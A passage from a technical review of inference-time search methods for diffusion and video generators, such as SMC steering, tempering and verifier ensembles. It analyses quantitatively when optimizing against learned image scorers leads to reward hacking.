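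| 1 | 4.1% | 0.17 | 19.3% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 11.2% | 0.45 | 24.8% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 83.1% | 3.32 | 40.9% | 1.63 |

The effective sample size summarizes how evenly the weight is spread. For shares W₁, W₂ and so on, it is

ESS = 1 / (W₁² + W₂² + …),

which ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to the number of particles, when all have the same. It is 1.4 at full strength and 3.5 at quarter strength. If the algorithm fills the four places by independent draws, there is a 48% chance at full strength that all four go to copies of the top particle. At quarter strength the chance is 3%.

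This concentration is reasonable if the scores are right, but early scores often aren't. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) trained a small diffusion model on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians and compared its one-step predictions with the true data. The predictions were accurate near the end of denoising and essentially random near the start. If the four rewards above were random too, full-strength resampling would still discard three of the four particles about half the time. Copies made early can diverge as the sampler adds noise, so the finished images may differ, but they all descend from a partial image picked by chance.

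Early scores are also biased. The ideal weight for a partial image depends on the average of exp(r/α) over all the finished images it could become, but the usual shortcut scores a single blurred average of those images. Suppose α = 1 and one partial image has a 10% chance of finishing with a reward of 4 and otherwise finishes with 0. Its ideal value is log(0.9 + 0.1e⁴) ≈ 1.85. A second partial image that always finishes with a reward of 1 has a value of 1, so the first should get more weight. But the first image's average reward is 0.4, so an algorithm that relied on averages would usually discard it.

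### Steering without gradients

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure in a method called Feynman-Kac steering. The method doesn't need the reward's gradient, so it works with any verifier that returns a number.

The method lets users weight particles at each stage by the latest change in predicted reward, as above, by the highest reward predicted so far, or by the sum of all predictions. A correction at the last step makes each version lead to the same tilted distribution in the limit of many particles. With few particles, the choice affects the results. Singhal and colleagues found that weighting by the highest reward so far gave the best prompt match on every generator they tried, but it could leave less varied particles than weighting by changes. They also describe a more extreme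 method, SVDD, that keeps only the best particle at each step and fills the population with copies of it.

For images, they used four particles and 100 denoising steps, with ImageReward as the verifier and resampling every 20 steps. They set α to 0.1, which strongly favors particles with higher predicted scores. ImageReward scores run from about −2 to 2, and a particle whose predicted score is 0.5 higher than another's gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight.

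Their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 include a version that nudges each particle along the reward's gradient. GenEval and HPS are the held-out scores.

| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.187 | 0.44 | 0.245 |
| Gradient guidance, one particle | 0.668 | 0.45 | 0.245 |
| Best of 4 | 0.737 | 0.52 | 0.265 |
| Feynman-Kac steering, 4 particles | 0.898 | 0.54 | 0.263 |
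| Feynman-Kac steering with gradients, 4 particles | 1.290 | 0.56 | 0.268 |

Gradient guidance on its own looks like reward hacking. It raised ImageReward by 0.48, but GenEval barely changed and HPS didn't change. Best-of-4 reached a similar ImageReward score and substantially improved both of these held-out scores. Adding gradients to Feynman-Kac steering had the same effect as gradient guidance alone, on a smaller scale. It raised ImageReward by another 0.39, but GenEval by only 0.02 and HPS by only 0.005.

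Without gradients, Feynman-Kac steering shows little sign of reward hacking with four particles. It scored higher than best-of-4 on ImageReward and GenEval for all four generators tested, and on HPS for three. For the fourth, HPS fell from 0.265 to 0.263 (see the table). On SDXL, ImageReward rose from 1.236 to 1.298, GenEval from 0.635 to 0.649 and HPS from 0.296 to 0.302. These differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them, and four particles is too few to show what happens under strong optimization.

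### Adding gradients and tempering

*Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) makes a stronger claim for its method, Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS). DAS combines SMC with the gradient of the reward and is meant to correct the damage that gradients can do.

An ordinary denoising step draws the next partial image from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². DAS shifts the mean towards higher predicted reward:

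μ + σ² (λ/α) ∇r̂

Shifting the proposal alone would not produce the tilted distribution, as Sabour and colleagues also show for gradient guidance in general. DAS therefore multiplies each particle's weight by the probability density of its latest step under the original generator, divided by the density of the same step under the shifted proposal. This lowers the particle's weight if the generator would rarely take that step by itself. DAS resamples only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, which avoids discarding particles when their weights are nearly equal.

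The factor λ is the tempering. It starts at 0, so that the reward has no influence on pure noise, and rises to 1 by the formula

λ = (1 + γ)ⁿ − 1,

where n is the number of steps taken so far. With the usual setting of γ = 0.008, λ is 0.08 after 10 steps and 0.49 after 50, and it reaches 1 after about 90 of the 100 steps. Tempering reduces the gradient's push as well as the weights. In the four-particle example, this means working at something like quarter strength while the predictions are poor and leaving full strength for the end, when they are reliable.

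Kim and colleagues tested DAS mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They targeted the aesthetic score in one set of experiments, with animal names as prompts, and PickScore in another, with prompts from a human-preference dataset. They checked the results with two held-out scores, HPSv2 (a version of HPS) and ImageReward, and with two measures of variety. Truncated CLIP Entropy (TCE) measures how widely images spread in CLIP's feature space, and the LPIPS distance is the average perceptual difference between pairs of images. A higher value on either measure means more variety.

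The comparison covered fine-tuning methods (DDPO, TDPO, DiffusionDPO and AlignProp, the last with and without a KL penalty) and three gradient-guidance methods (DPS, FreeDoM and MPGD). In the plotted results, the fine-tuned models mostly reached high target scores but did badly on held-out scores and variety. Gradient guidance preserved both but hardly raised the target score. DAS did well on all three measures. AlignProp did badly on held-out scores and variety even with the KL penalty, although penalized fine-tuning aims for the same tilted distribution.

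With PickScore as the target, the exact results for DAS were:

| Generator | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | TCE | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.220 | 0.284 | 0.41 | 46.0 | 0.662 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DAS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 1.06 | 46.0 | 0.647 |
| SDXL | 0.225 | 0.285 | 0.82 | 46.1 | 0.568 |
| SDXL with DAS | 0.255 | 0.306 | 1.40 | 46.1 | 0.608 |

This is good evidence that the images improved. The rise in ImageReward is stronger evidence than the rise in HPSv2, because HPSv2 and PickScore are both built on CLIP. SDXL fine-tuned with DiffusionDPO scored lower on PickScore (0.23) and ImageReward (1.24) than SDXL with DAS. The variety of images hardly changed with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and with SDXL it rose slightly on one of the two measures.

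PickScore is probably an easy case, though, since people's choices reflect prompt match as well as looks. The aesthetic predictor is a harder test because it ignores the prompt. In one experiment, each method could request only 1,024 aesthetic scores and had to train a small network to predict the rest. SEIKO, a fine-tuning method, reached an aesthetic score of 6.88, with an ImageReward score of −0.31 and an LPIPS distance of 0.51. DAS reached 6.77, with an ImageReward score of 1.25 and an LPIPS distance of 0.66. The 0.11 difference in aesthetic score is too small to explain the gaps in the other two measures, so DAS did far less damage than fine-tuning.

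A test with more particles gave a similar result. Kim and colleagues ran best-of-N, plain SMC and DAS with up to 128 particles each, using PickScore as the target and HPSv2 as the check. DAS scored highest on both across the range of compute. To check against human preferences, however, they relied on example images rather than panel ratings.

### What the tempering test shows

Without tempering, the method over-optimized the aesthetic score even with 32 particles. ImageReward scores were low, and the partial images were further than the tempered version's from those the generator normally handles. With tempering, 4 or 8 particles were enough for high aesthetic and ImageReward scores. Several tempering schedules worked about equally well.

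The tempered and untempered versions have the same target distribution, and tempering changes only how the sampler reaches it. So the damage in the untempered runs must have come largely from bad sampling, such as strong early gradients computed from poor predictions, and not from the choice of target.

This supports tempering as a remedy for one cause of hacking, but it doesn't show that the target itself is safe. Kim and colleagues treat over-optimization mainly as a failure to sample the tilted distribution accurately, and they illustrate it with two-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians in which fine-tuned models cover only some of the target's clusters. The reward in those tests is a simple formula with no mistakes to exploit, so the tests measure sampling accuracy but not what happens when a verifier overrates bad images.

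Their theorems have the same limit, since neither involves what people think of the images. One shows that DAS converges to the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows. The other shows that tempering never increases an upper bound on the sampling error.

### Rare errors under exact sampling

Suppose one in a million of a generator's images has a flaw that makes the verifier overrate it, and the other images all get the same score. The table shows how common the flaw would be among exact samples from the tilted distribution.

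| Reward advantage of the flawed images | Share of the tilted distribution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5α | 0.015% |
| 10α | 2.2% |
| 15α | 77% |
| 20α | 99.8% |

The change is abrupt because the reward is exponentiated. In this example, flawed images become the majority once their reward advantage exceeds α log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8α. The KL term doesn't prevent this, since making this rare type of image almost universal adds at most 13.8 nats of divergence, and a large enough reward advantage outweighs that penalty.

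In DAS, 20α is small because α is tiny. Kim and colleagues used α = 0.01 for the aesthetic score, so 20α is 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Real images don't all score the same, so a flawed image would need to outscore the best ordinary images by about 0.2 points, which is not a demanding margin. For PickScore they used α = 0.0001. The gain of 0.036 in the table above is 360 times α, so the target allows up to 360 nats of departure from the generator to obtain it. The departure of best-of-96 is 3.6 nats.

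These settings suggest that DAS's images are far from exact samples of its target distribution. The DrawBench results imply that aesthetic scores of FLUX.1-dev images for the same prompt have a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 is similar, then under the normal model, tilting with α = 0.01 would raise the average score by 0.24²/0.01 ≈ 5.8 points, past the top of the scale. The normal model must fail long before that point, but the calculation shows that exact samples would come from the extreme end of what the generator can produce. DAS's images are much more ordinary, scoring around 6.8 in the limited-feedback experiment, where α was even smaller.

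The good held-out scores are therefore unlikely to result from sampling the tilted distribution exactly. More plausibly, 16 particles, 100 steps and gentle tempering allow only moderate optimization. If so, a better sampler with the same α could produce more reward hacking.

### Can a small population find the error?

A small population gives some unintended protection. In best-of-16, the chance of sampling a one-in-a-million flaw is at most 16 in a million. Feynman-Kac steering without gradients raises this limit because resampling copies promising particles. With k particles, each resampling can multiply the expected number of flawed descendants by at most k. With four particles and four resamplings before the end, the chance is therefore at most 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. With 16 particles, the same calculation gives 16⁵ in a million, which is more than 100% and so provides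 no useful limit.

This is a worst case, because it requires every resampling to pick the one partial image most likely to end up flawed, and early predictions are rarely good enough for that. In practice, a small gradient-free population will probably miss most flaws this rare, along with most good images that are equally rare.

DAS has no such limit, since gradients move every particle towards higher predicted reward without relying on a lucky draw. The weights are supposed to compensate by penalizing steps the generator would rarely take, but only a particle's weight relative to the others matters. If the gradient pushes all 16 particles towards the same error, they all incur a similar penalty, which cancels out when the algorithm divides each weight by the total. An unlimited population would include some particles that had not moved towards the error, but a population of 16 may not.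 The effective sample size would then stay high despite the error, because the weights would be nearly equal.

Some targets limit rare errors by construction. Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, use SMC to avoid an unwanted kind of image, c, with the target

p*(x) ∝ p(x) (1 − P(c | x))^λ,

where P(c | x) is the estimated probability that image x is of the unwanted kind and λ here sets how strongly to avoid it. The extra factor can never exceed 1. If half of the generator's ordinary images are clearly free of c, no image can become more than twice as common, however badly the classifier misjudges it. A one-in-a-million flaw would stay at two in a million or less.

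The protection depends on acceptable images already being common. If only one image in 10,000 were acceptable, as with the clock at 4:45, the same formula could make an error up to 10,000 times as common. The formula also assumes exact samples, which a sampler with few particles may not produce. Takagi and Sugiyama report better trade-offs between avoidance, quality and variety than earlier methods, in tests that include Gaussian mixtures and images.

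### A competitor's comparison with best-of-N

Sabour and colleagues also ran Feynman-Kac steering on UniGenBench++. With FLUX.1-dev, it scored 66.13, between the scores of best-of-8 and best-of-16. Best-of-64 scored 70.93 with the same number of function evaluations as Feynman-Kac steering.

Singhal and colleagues found the reverse with four particles. Sabour and colleagues were presenting a rival method and had less incentive to tune SMC, which is one reason for caution. SMC is sensitive to α, the resampling schedule and how the reward is spread over the path, and settings that suit ImageReward may not suit a vision-language model whose scores have a different range.

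The result also makes sense because clean-image estimates are blurred early in denoising, and a vision-language model can't tell from a blur whether a sign has the right words on it. If early resampling cuts the population down to a few ancestors before the important details exist, much of the remaining compute goes into variations on the same few pictures. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it scores only finished images.

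A lower benchmark score doesn't by itself indicate hacking, because Feynman-Kac steering may also have reached a lower verifier score than best-of-64.

Sabour and colleagues' flow-map method can also serve as an SMC sampler. It uses another form of tempering, multiplying the predicted reward by t, which in their notation runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image. The logarithm of each particle's weight then reduces to the integral of the predicted reward along its path from 0 to t. The flow map's sharper predictions should make early resampling less arbitrary, but they don't correct the verifier's mistakes about finished images.

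### Newer samplers for the same target

Three other methods try to sample the tilted distribution more accurately or with less compute. Each addresses a weakness of SMC but could also make it easier to find images that the verifier overrates.

Diffusion Tree Sampling, from Jain and colleagues, stores partial images as branches of a tree and reuses the rewards from earlier images when it generates later ones. In each round it follows a promising branch, adds a new step, completes the image and scores it. It then uses that score to update the estimated value of every partial image along the way, so scores of finished images gradually replace guesses from blurred ones. If one of ten completions of a partial image scored 4 and the other nine scored 0, the partial image's estimated value at α = 1 would be 1.85, the ideal value in the earlier example.

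The method converges to the tilted distribution as the number of rounds grows. When generating a chosen class on two small image datasets, it matched the FID of the best rival with up to ten times less compute. FID is a partial check on hacking, since the search did not optimize it directly. For text prompts, Jain and colleagues used a variant that searches for high rewards instead of sampling, and it matched best-of-N with up to five times less compute. That result measures how efficiently the variant raises the verifier's score. Because the method passes rewards back correctly, a partial image also gets credit for a rare finish that the verifier overrates.

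Ordinary SMC moves particles much as the generator would and uses the reward only afterwards, so most particles can end up in low-reward regions. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the proposal by learning a function that estimates how promising each partial image is and tilting every denoising step towards the promising ones. If the function were perfect, all the weights would be equal and resampling would be unnecessary.

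Learning this function from a few noisy samples is unstable, so each update can move the sampler only a limited KL distance, called the trust region. This distance is measured from the latest version of the sampler, so many small updates can still take it far from the original generator. The trust region therefore does not reliably protect against hacking. Wang and colleagues report higher scores on their main objectives at equal inference budgets, for both text and images. They also analyse the trade-off between quality and variety, which is relevant to one of the three kinds of damage.

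Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, argue that if only a small fraction ε of starting noises leads towards high-reward images, SMC may need on the order of 1/ε particles, and that tempering of the kind used in DAS can't fully make up for a bad start. Their method, PATHS, runs several chains of small random changes to the noise before SMC begins. The coldest chain uses the full reward, while the hotter ones weight it by a half, a quarter or an eighth. Hotter chains explore more widely and are less likely to get stuck than colder ones, but they don't settle.

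At intervals, neighbouring chains may swap their noises. With r_c and r_h as the predicted rewards of the colder and hotter chains' noises, and T_c and T_h as the chains' temperatures, the probability of a swap is

min(1, exp[(r_h − r_c)(1/T_c − 1/T_h)/α]).

A swap that brings a higher predicted reward into the colder chain always goes through, so high-reward noises pass down to the chain that supplies SMC with its starting noises. Oh and colleagues tested PATHS on prompts that specify the positions or number of objects. They report better alignment than DAS and other samplers, with the largest gains on complex prompts.

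For these tasks, rare high-reward images are often the correct ones, and missing them is the main problem. But the swap rule depends only on the predicted reward, so it moves a rare verifier error into the cold chain as readily as a rare correct layout. The prediction also comes from pure noise, where one-step estimates were close to random in Jain and colleagues' test. Oh and colleagues expect it to work better with recent few-step generators, whose early predictions are more reliable.

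## Does choosing or combining verifiers reduce hacking?

A better sampler can't correct a verifier's errors in scoring finished images, so the other remedy is to change the verifier, by combining several or choosing one that suits the task. Combining should help when the verifiers make different errors, because an image that one verifier overrates will usually get ordinary scores from the others.

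### Averaging ranks

Ma and colleagues combined the aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore and ImageReward into an ensemble. Adding the raw scores would let the verifier with the widest scale dominate, since aesthetic scores differ by tenths of a point and CLIPScores by hundredths. The ensemble instead ranks all the candidates by each verifier and picks the one with the best average rank. With three candidates, this might look as follows:

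| Image | Aesthetic rank | CLIPScore rank | ImageReward rank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |

B wins with an average rank of 1.67, although two of the three verifiers preferred another image. A would lose even if its aesthetic score were much higher, because only the order of the scores counts.

Averaging ranks across three verifiers gives some protection against an image that fools only one of them. Suppose there are 96 candidates, and one ranks first with one verifier and in the middle with the other two. Its average rank is about 33. If the three rankings were unrelated, the winner's average rank would typically be about 12, so this image would nearly always lose. An image that fools two verifiers and ranks in the middle with the third averages about 17, and it could win if the third ranked it a little higher.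 Because the aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore share CLIP-L features, an error in those features could affect two of the three rankings.

On DrawBench, with best-of-96 on FLUX.1-dev, searching with the ensemble raised the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 6.06, CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.77 and ImageReward from 0.97 to 1.41. The Gemini grade rose from 84.29 to 88.18, the highest in the comparison, while searching with ImageReward alone reached 87.09. The ensemble lowered none of the scores, whereas searching with the aesthetic predictor alone lowered CLIPScore, and searching with CLIPScore alone lowered the aesthetic score.

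The ensemble achieved this by choosing images that were fairly good on both looks and prompt match, without removing the conflict between the two. Its gains in aesthetic score, CLIPScore and ImageReward were 46%, 55% and 72% of those from searching with each verifier alone. The normal model from earlier sections, with correlations taken from the single-verifier searches, predicts 46%, 63% and 75%. The figures are coarse, but the fit suggests that the ensemble behaved like any average of three partly conflicting scores.

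Gemini's grade, the only held-out score here, rose throughout a separate series of runs, from 85.17 after 4 rounds of search to 86.42 after 16 and 88.08 after 64. After 64 rounds, accuracy to the prompt had risen from 89.35 to 93.83 and emotional resonance from 73.99 to 79.34, while internal consistency had not changed. The gain in prompt accuracy makes it less likely that the search was merely finding images with a mood that Gemini scores highly.

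Riise and colleagues tried the same ensemble on their autoregressive generator, Infinity-2B. Best-of-390 again raised all three scores. But ImageReward fell from 1.21 at 54 images to 1.16 at 195, and CLIPScore also fell slightly. A larger search of this kind should not do worse on average, so ImageReward gaps of about 0.05 may be noise.

### When one member beats the ensemble

T2I-CompBench gives a different answer. Ma and colleagues searched 64 candidates for each image and scored the results for 1,800 prompts.

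| Verifier | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Numeracy | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
| CLIPScore | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |
| Ensemble | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |

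In every category, the ensemble improved scores by only 71% to 85% as much as ImageReward alone. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the aesthetic predictor, which can't assess how well an image matches its prompt, as this benchmark requires. Used alone, the predictor lowered the texture score. It could be useful on DrawBench, where the Gemini grader also rated originality and visual quality.

ImageReward may have had a slight advantage on colour, shape and texture, because the benchmark measures those with a question-answering version of BLIP, the model ImageReward is based on. But the ensemble also scored lower than ImageReward on spatial layout and numeracy, which the benchmark measures with an object detector.

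Adding an irrelevant verifier to an average can cancel the benefit of combining two useful ones. Suppose that two verifiers each measure quality plus an independent error that varies as much as quality does. Each has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, and their average has a correlation of 0.82. Adding a third verifier whose scores vary as much as the others' but have nothing to do with quality lowers the average's correlation to 0.71. A verifier that prefers worse images would lower it further.

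Averaging verifiers also can't remove an error they all share. In the earlier model of a shared bias, where quality, the bias and each verifier's own error are equally large, best-of-64 raises quality by 1.35 units with one verifier and by 1.53 with the average of three. The gain can't exceed 1.65, however many verifiers are averaged. In each case, the shared bias rises by as much as quality does. Adding verifiers of the same kind therefore improves the images but also makes the search select more strongly for the shared error.

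### Adding rewards together

Ranks have no gradient, so noise optimization needs another way to combine verifiers. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, used a weighted sum of four: CLIPScore, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. They restricted the method to generators that make an image in one step, which avoids passing gradients back through a long chain of denoising steps. Each update is

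z ← z + η ∇[K(z) + Σ λᵢ rᵢ(G(z))],

where G(z) is the image from noise z, rᵢ is the score from verifier i, λᵢ is its weight, and K(z) discourages noise of an unusual length. The search runs for 50 steps and returns the highest-scoring image it passed through.

Eyring and colleagues offered the sum partly as a protection against reward hacking. They tested it on SD-Turbo, with the aesthetic predictor held out:

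| Rewards used | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

The sum of the four rewards gave the best prompt match and slightly raised the aesthetic score, which ImageReward alone had slightly lowered. This reduced the trade-off, though the held-out aesthetic predictor and three of the four rewards are all built on CLIP. Most of the improvement in prompt match came from ImageReward, which alone achieved 92% to 95% of the gains from all four.

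In a smaller comparison, Eyring and colleagues optimized a poor verifier, CLIPScore, on its own. CLIPScore rose from 0.362 to 0.483, and colour accuracy rose from 60.4% to 70.1%. Optimizing all four rewards together raised CLIPScore only to 0.437 but raised colour accuracy to 82.1%, so the higher CLIPScore did not bring more accurate colours. Crowd workers also preferred images from the four-reward search to plain SD-Turbo images in 77% of comparisons, so any remaining hacking did not spoil the images overall. They did not judge the single-reward versions, so this result supports the method as a whole more than it supports combining rewards.

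In *CARINOX*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) used a more systematic method to choose which scores to add together. They measured how well 12 automatic scores agreed with human ratings of images in each category of T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of the benchmark. No score was best in every category. CLIPScore never ranked among the best, and scorers that ignore the prompt agreed poorly with the ratings. The four that most often came in the top three were HPS, ImageReward, VQAScore and DA Score, which breaks a prompt into separate claims and asks a model whether each one holds.

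CARINOX also prevents any one reward from dominating the optimization. In a plain sum, the reward with the steepest gradient determines how the noise changes, even if its intended weight is small. CARINOX computes each reward's gradient separately, clips it to a maximum length of 0.01, and then adds the four gradients. It runs this optimization from five random noises and keeps the image with the highest total reward.

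In a human study with 200 prompts, people rated how well each image matched its prompt, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1:

| Method | SD-Turbo | SDXL-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ReNO | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| New rewards and clipping, one noise | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| CARINOX, five noises | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The third row is the fairest comparison with ReNO because it also starts from one noise sample. The gain of 0.05 on each generator reflects both the new rewards and the clipping, so it can't be credited to the choice of verifiers alone. Still, these human judgements are the best evidence here that a carefully chosen combination can produce images that people consider more accurate. They provide little evidence about whether the images also look better.

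The automatic results also show that combining verifiers can raise the average score while doing worse than a single verifier in some categories. On SD-Turbo, the sum had the highest mean over eight categories (0.55, against 0.53 for DA Score alone) but came first in only three of them. DA Score alone did much better than the sum on shape (0.81 against 0.73) and slightly better on colour, while HPS alone did best on numeracy and both kinds of spatial layout. Someone who only needs correct shapes would do better with DA Score alone, although its lead may come partly from its resemblance to the benchmark's own question-answering test.

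Kasaei and colleagues selected their rewards using ratings from the same benchmark on which they then tested the method. HRS, a second benchmark, is a cleaner test, and the one-noise version also beat ReNO there, with a mean score of 0.43 against 0.35 on SD-Turbo. Beyond about 50 steps, the benchmark scores levelled off and in some categories fell slightly, so combining rewards did not make unlimited optimization safe.

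### Matching the verifier to the task

Riise and colleagues compared verifiers by accuracy and running time. Each verifier selected from 195 images per prompt, generated with Infinity-2B. The scores are from T2I-CompBench++, and the ensemble's time is the sum of its members' times.

| Verifier | Time per image | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Numeracy | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
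| None | – | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 19 ms | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| CLIPScore | 14 ms | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| ImageReward | 25 ms | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Ensemble | 58 ms | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 500 ms | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

LLaVA-OneVision is a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, fine-tuned here to judge how well outputs match their prompts. It was far better than ImageReward at spatial layout but slightly worse at colour, shape and texture. It needed 15.3 GB of graphics memory, while ImageReward needed 1.7 GB.

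Generating the 195 candidates takes 156 seconds at 800 milliseconds per image. Checking them takes about 5 seconds with ImageReward and 98 with LLaVA-OneVision. In the total time needed to generate and check 195 candidates with LLaVA-OneVision, a search with ImageReward could cover about 307, but under the normal model this would increase ImageReward's gains by only 5%. The slower verifier is therefore a much better use of the time for spatial prompts, but there is no reason to use it for colour.

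Riise and colleagues also used the two verifiers in sequence, with ImageReward choosing among the images that LLaVA-OneVision had rated equally good. The texture score rose from 0.72 to 0.75 and numeracy from 0.62 to 0.64, while spatial layout slipped from 0.36 to 0.35. If the tie-break was the only change, it made up most of LLaVA-OneVision's deficit on simple attributes and kept nearly all of its advantage on layout. This looks like a better way to combine the two than averaging, because ImageReward can't override the stronger verifier's ratings.

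Riise and colleagues inferred from benchmark scores and example images that these two verifiers showed the least hacking on compositional prompts, but they did not measure how often hacking occurred. The benchmark doesn't test for badly drawn hands, which appeared in their ring-and-hat example even with these verifiers. The pattern for ImageReward matches the FLUX.1-dev results, so it probably isn't specific to autoregressive generators.

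A verifier can also be made faster. The usual vision-language judge needs a finished image and has to encode it again. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a verifier that scores candidates from an intermediate layer's output in a one-step generator, so the generator can skip its remaining layers for rejected candidates. Choosing the best of six took 767 milliseconds, compared with 1,662 for a standard judge.

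Given the time that the standard judge needed for best-of-2, best-of-4 and best-of-6, search with the new verifier scored 3.1%, 1.7% and 0.5% higher on GenEval. However, Bucciarelli and colleagues trained the verifier on labels from GenEval's own automatic evaluator, so the benchmark can't reveal mistakes that the verifier learned from those labels. The verifier also can't detect flaws that arise in the generator's later layers or when the generator turns its internal representation into pixels, because it runs before those steps.

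### A verifier for one kind of image

General verifiers can fail badly on images unlike those in their training data. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*, the generator was FLUX.1-dev, lightly fine-tuned on 1,000 infrared images, and it often produced what looked like ordinary black-and-white photographs. Ordinary CLIP, trained mostly on colour photographs, gave the higher score to the worse of two synthetic infrared images in the paper's example.

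The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on infrared images and greyscale versions of matching photographs, with captions that named the type. Their verifier compares the candidate image with two versions of the caption:

score = (1 − α) × similarity to "infrared" caption − α × similarity to "greyscale" caption

With α = 0.5, the two terms have equal weight. The second term directly penalizes the generator's most common mistake, which a general verifier is not designed to do.

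Choosing the best of 12 candidates lowered FID from 74.58 to 66.74, a meaningful improvement on a measure that the search did not use. Zero-order search with the same compute reached 69.15. The experiment did not include a search with ordinary CLIP, so it shows that the specialist verifier works but not how much of the gain comes from specializing. A best-of-12 search is also a weak test, because the verifier was trained on one kind of fake infrared image and a much larger search might find another.

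### Scoring the whole set

An ensemble doesn't preserve variety among the selected images, because each verifier still scores one image at a time. If all three verifiers rank the same standard husky highest, averaging their ranks will keep selecting it.

The set-level verifiers that Ma and colleagues suggested could keep search from filling a set with similar images. A simple version could subtract a penalty for resembling images already in the set. Suppose the set already contains one husky, and the two best candidates score 8.9 and 8.5. The first has a similarity of 0.95 to the husky and the second only 0.30. If the penalty equals the similarity, the totals are 7.95 and 8.20, so the second candidate ranks higher. The user can increase the penalty to trade more quality for variety.

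Ma and colleagues tested the idea only in the ImageNet run described earlier, with FID as the verifier. Even a verifier that scores a whole set of images can be hacked. In the one-feature version of FID, if the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a set with half its images at −1 and half at +1 has the same mean and standard deviation. It therefore gets a perfect score of 0, even if it contains only two different images.

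Optimizing images one at a time doesn't always reduce variety, though. Eyring and colleagues made images from 50 starting noises for each of about 100 prompts, and their four-reward search made the results more varied. On SD-Turbo, the average DINO similarity between images fell from 0.770 to 0.712, and a measure based on LPIPS also showed more variety. One-step generators have unusually little variety to begin with. Each search also started from its own noise and took at most 50 steps, so separate searches had little chance to converge on the same picture.

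## Does search hack verifiers in video generation too?

Video search can improve one quality while worsening another, as image search does, but there is less evidence on whether it hacks verifiers. Video experiments use fewer candidates, rarely compare human judgements across search budgets, and seldom measure how much motion the selected clips contain.

A clip can fail in ways that a single image can't, because its objects have to move as the prompt says, keep their shape and identity from frame to frame, and behave in physically plausible ways. Each candidate also takes far more compute. In *VLMs are Good Teachers for Video Reasoning via Adaptive Test-Time Optimization* (Cheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the 5-billion-parameter generator Wan2.2-5B took 87 seconds to make one 89-frame clip, so best-of-5 took more than seven minutes per prompt. The largest search described below has 30 candidates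 per prompt, while several image experiments used hundreds.

Small searches give some protection. Under the N × p limit, a defect in one ordinary clip in a thousand can affect at most 3% of best-of-30 winners. The limit doesn't cover methods such as EvoSearch, which mutates the initial noise and partly denoised clips to find better ones (Song, Pfister and Song, 2026, *VQQA*). Small searches also do little against common faults. If 10% of ordinary clips are nearly still and the verifier ranks them all above the rest, best-of-5 returns a nearly still clip 41% of the time and best-of-20 does 88% of the time.

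### What video scorers can miss

| Scorer | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | A multimodal language model trained on people's scores for several aspects of a clip | Faults in one aspect, if a good overall impression raises every score |
| VisionReward | 29 weighted questions, designed to capture people's preferences | Faults that no question covers |
| VBench | 16 separate measures, such as motion smoothness, flicker and the presence of the right objects | Too little motion, on the measures that reward consistency |
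| Image scorers averaged over frames, such as CLIPScore and VQAScore | Each frame gets its own score | The order of events and the direction of movement |
| General VLM judge | Answers a question about a sample of frames | Anything between the sampled frames; faults the question doesn't mention |

An average over frames doesn't depend on their order, so a clip of a door opening has the same average when it is reversed to show the door closing.

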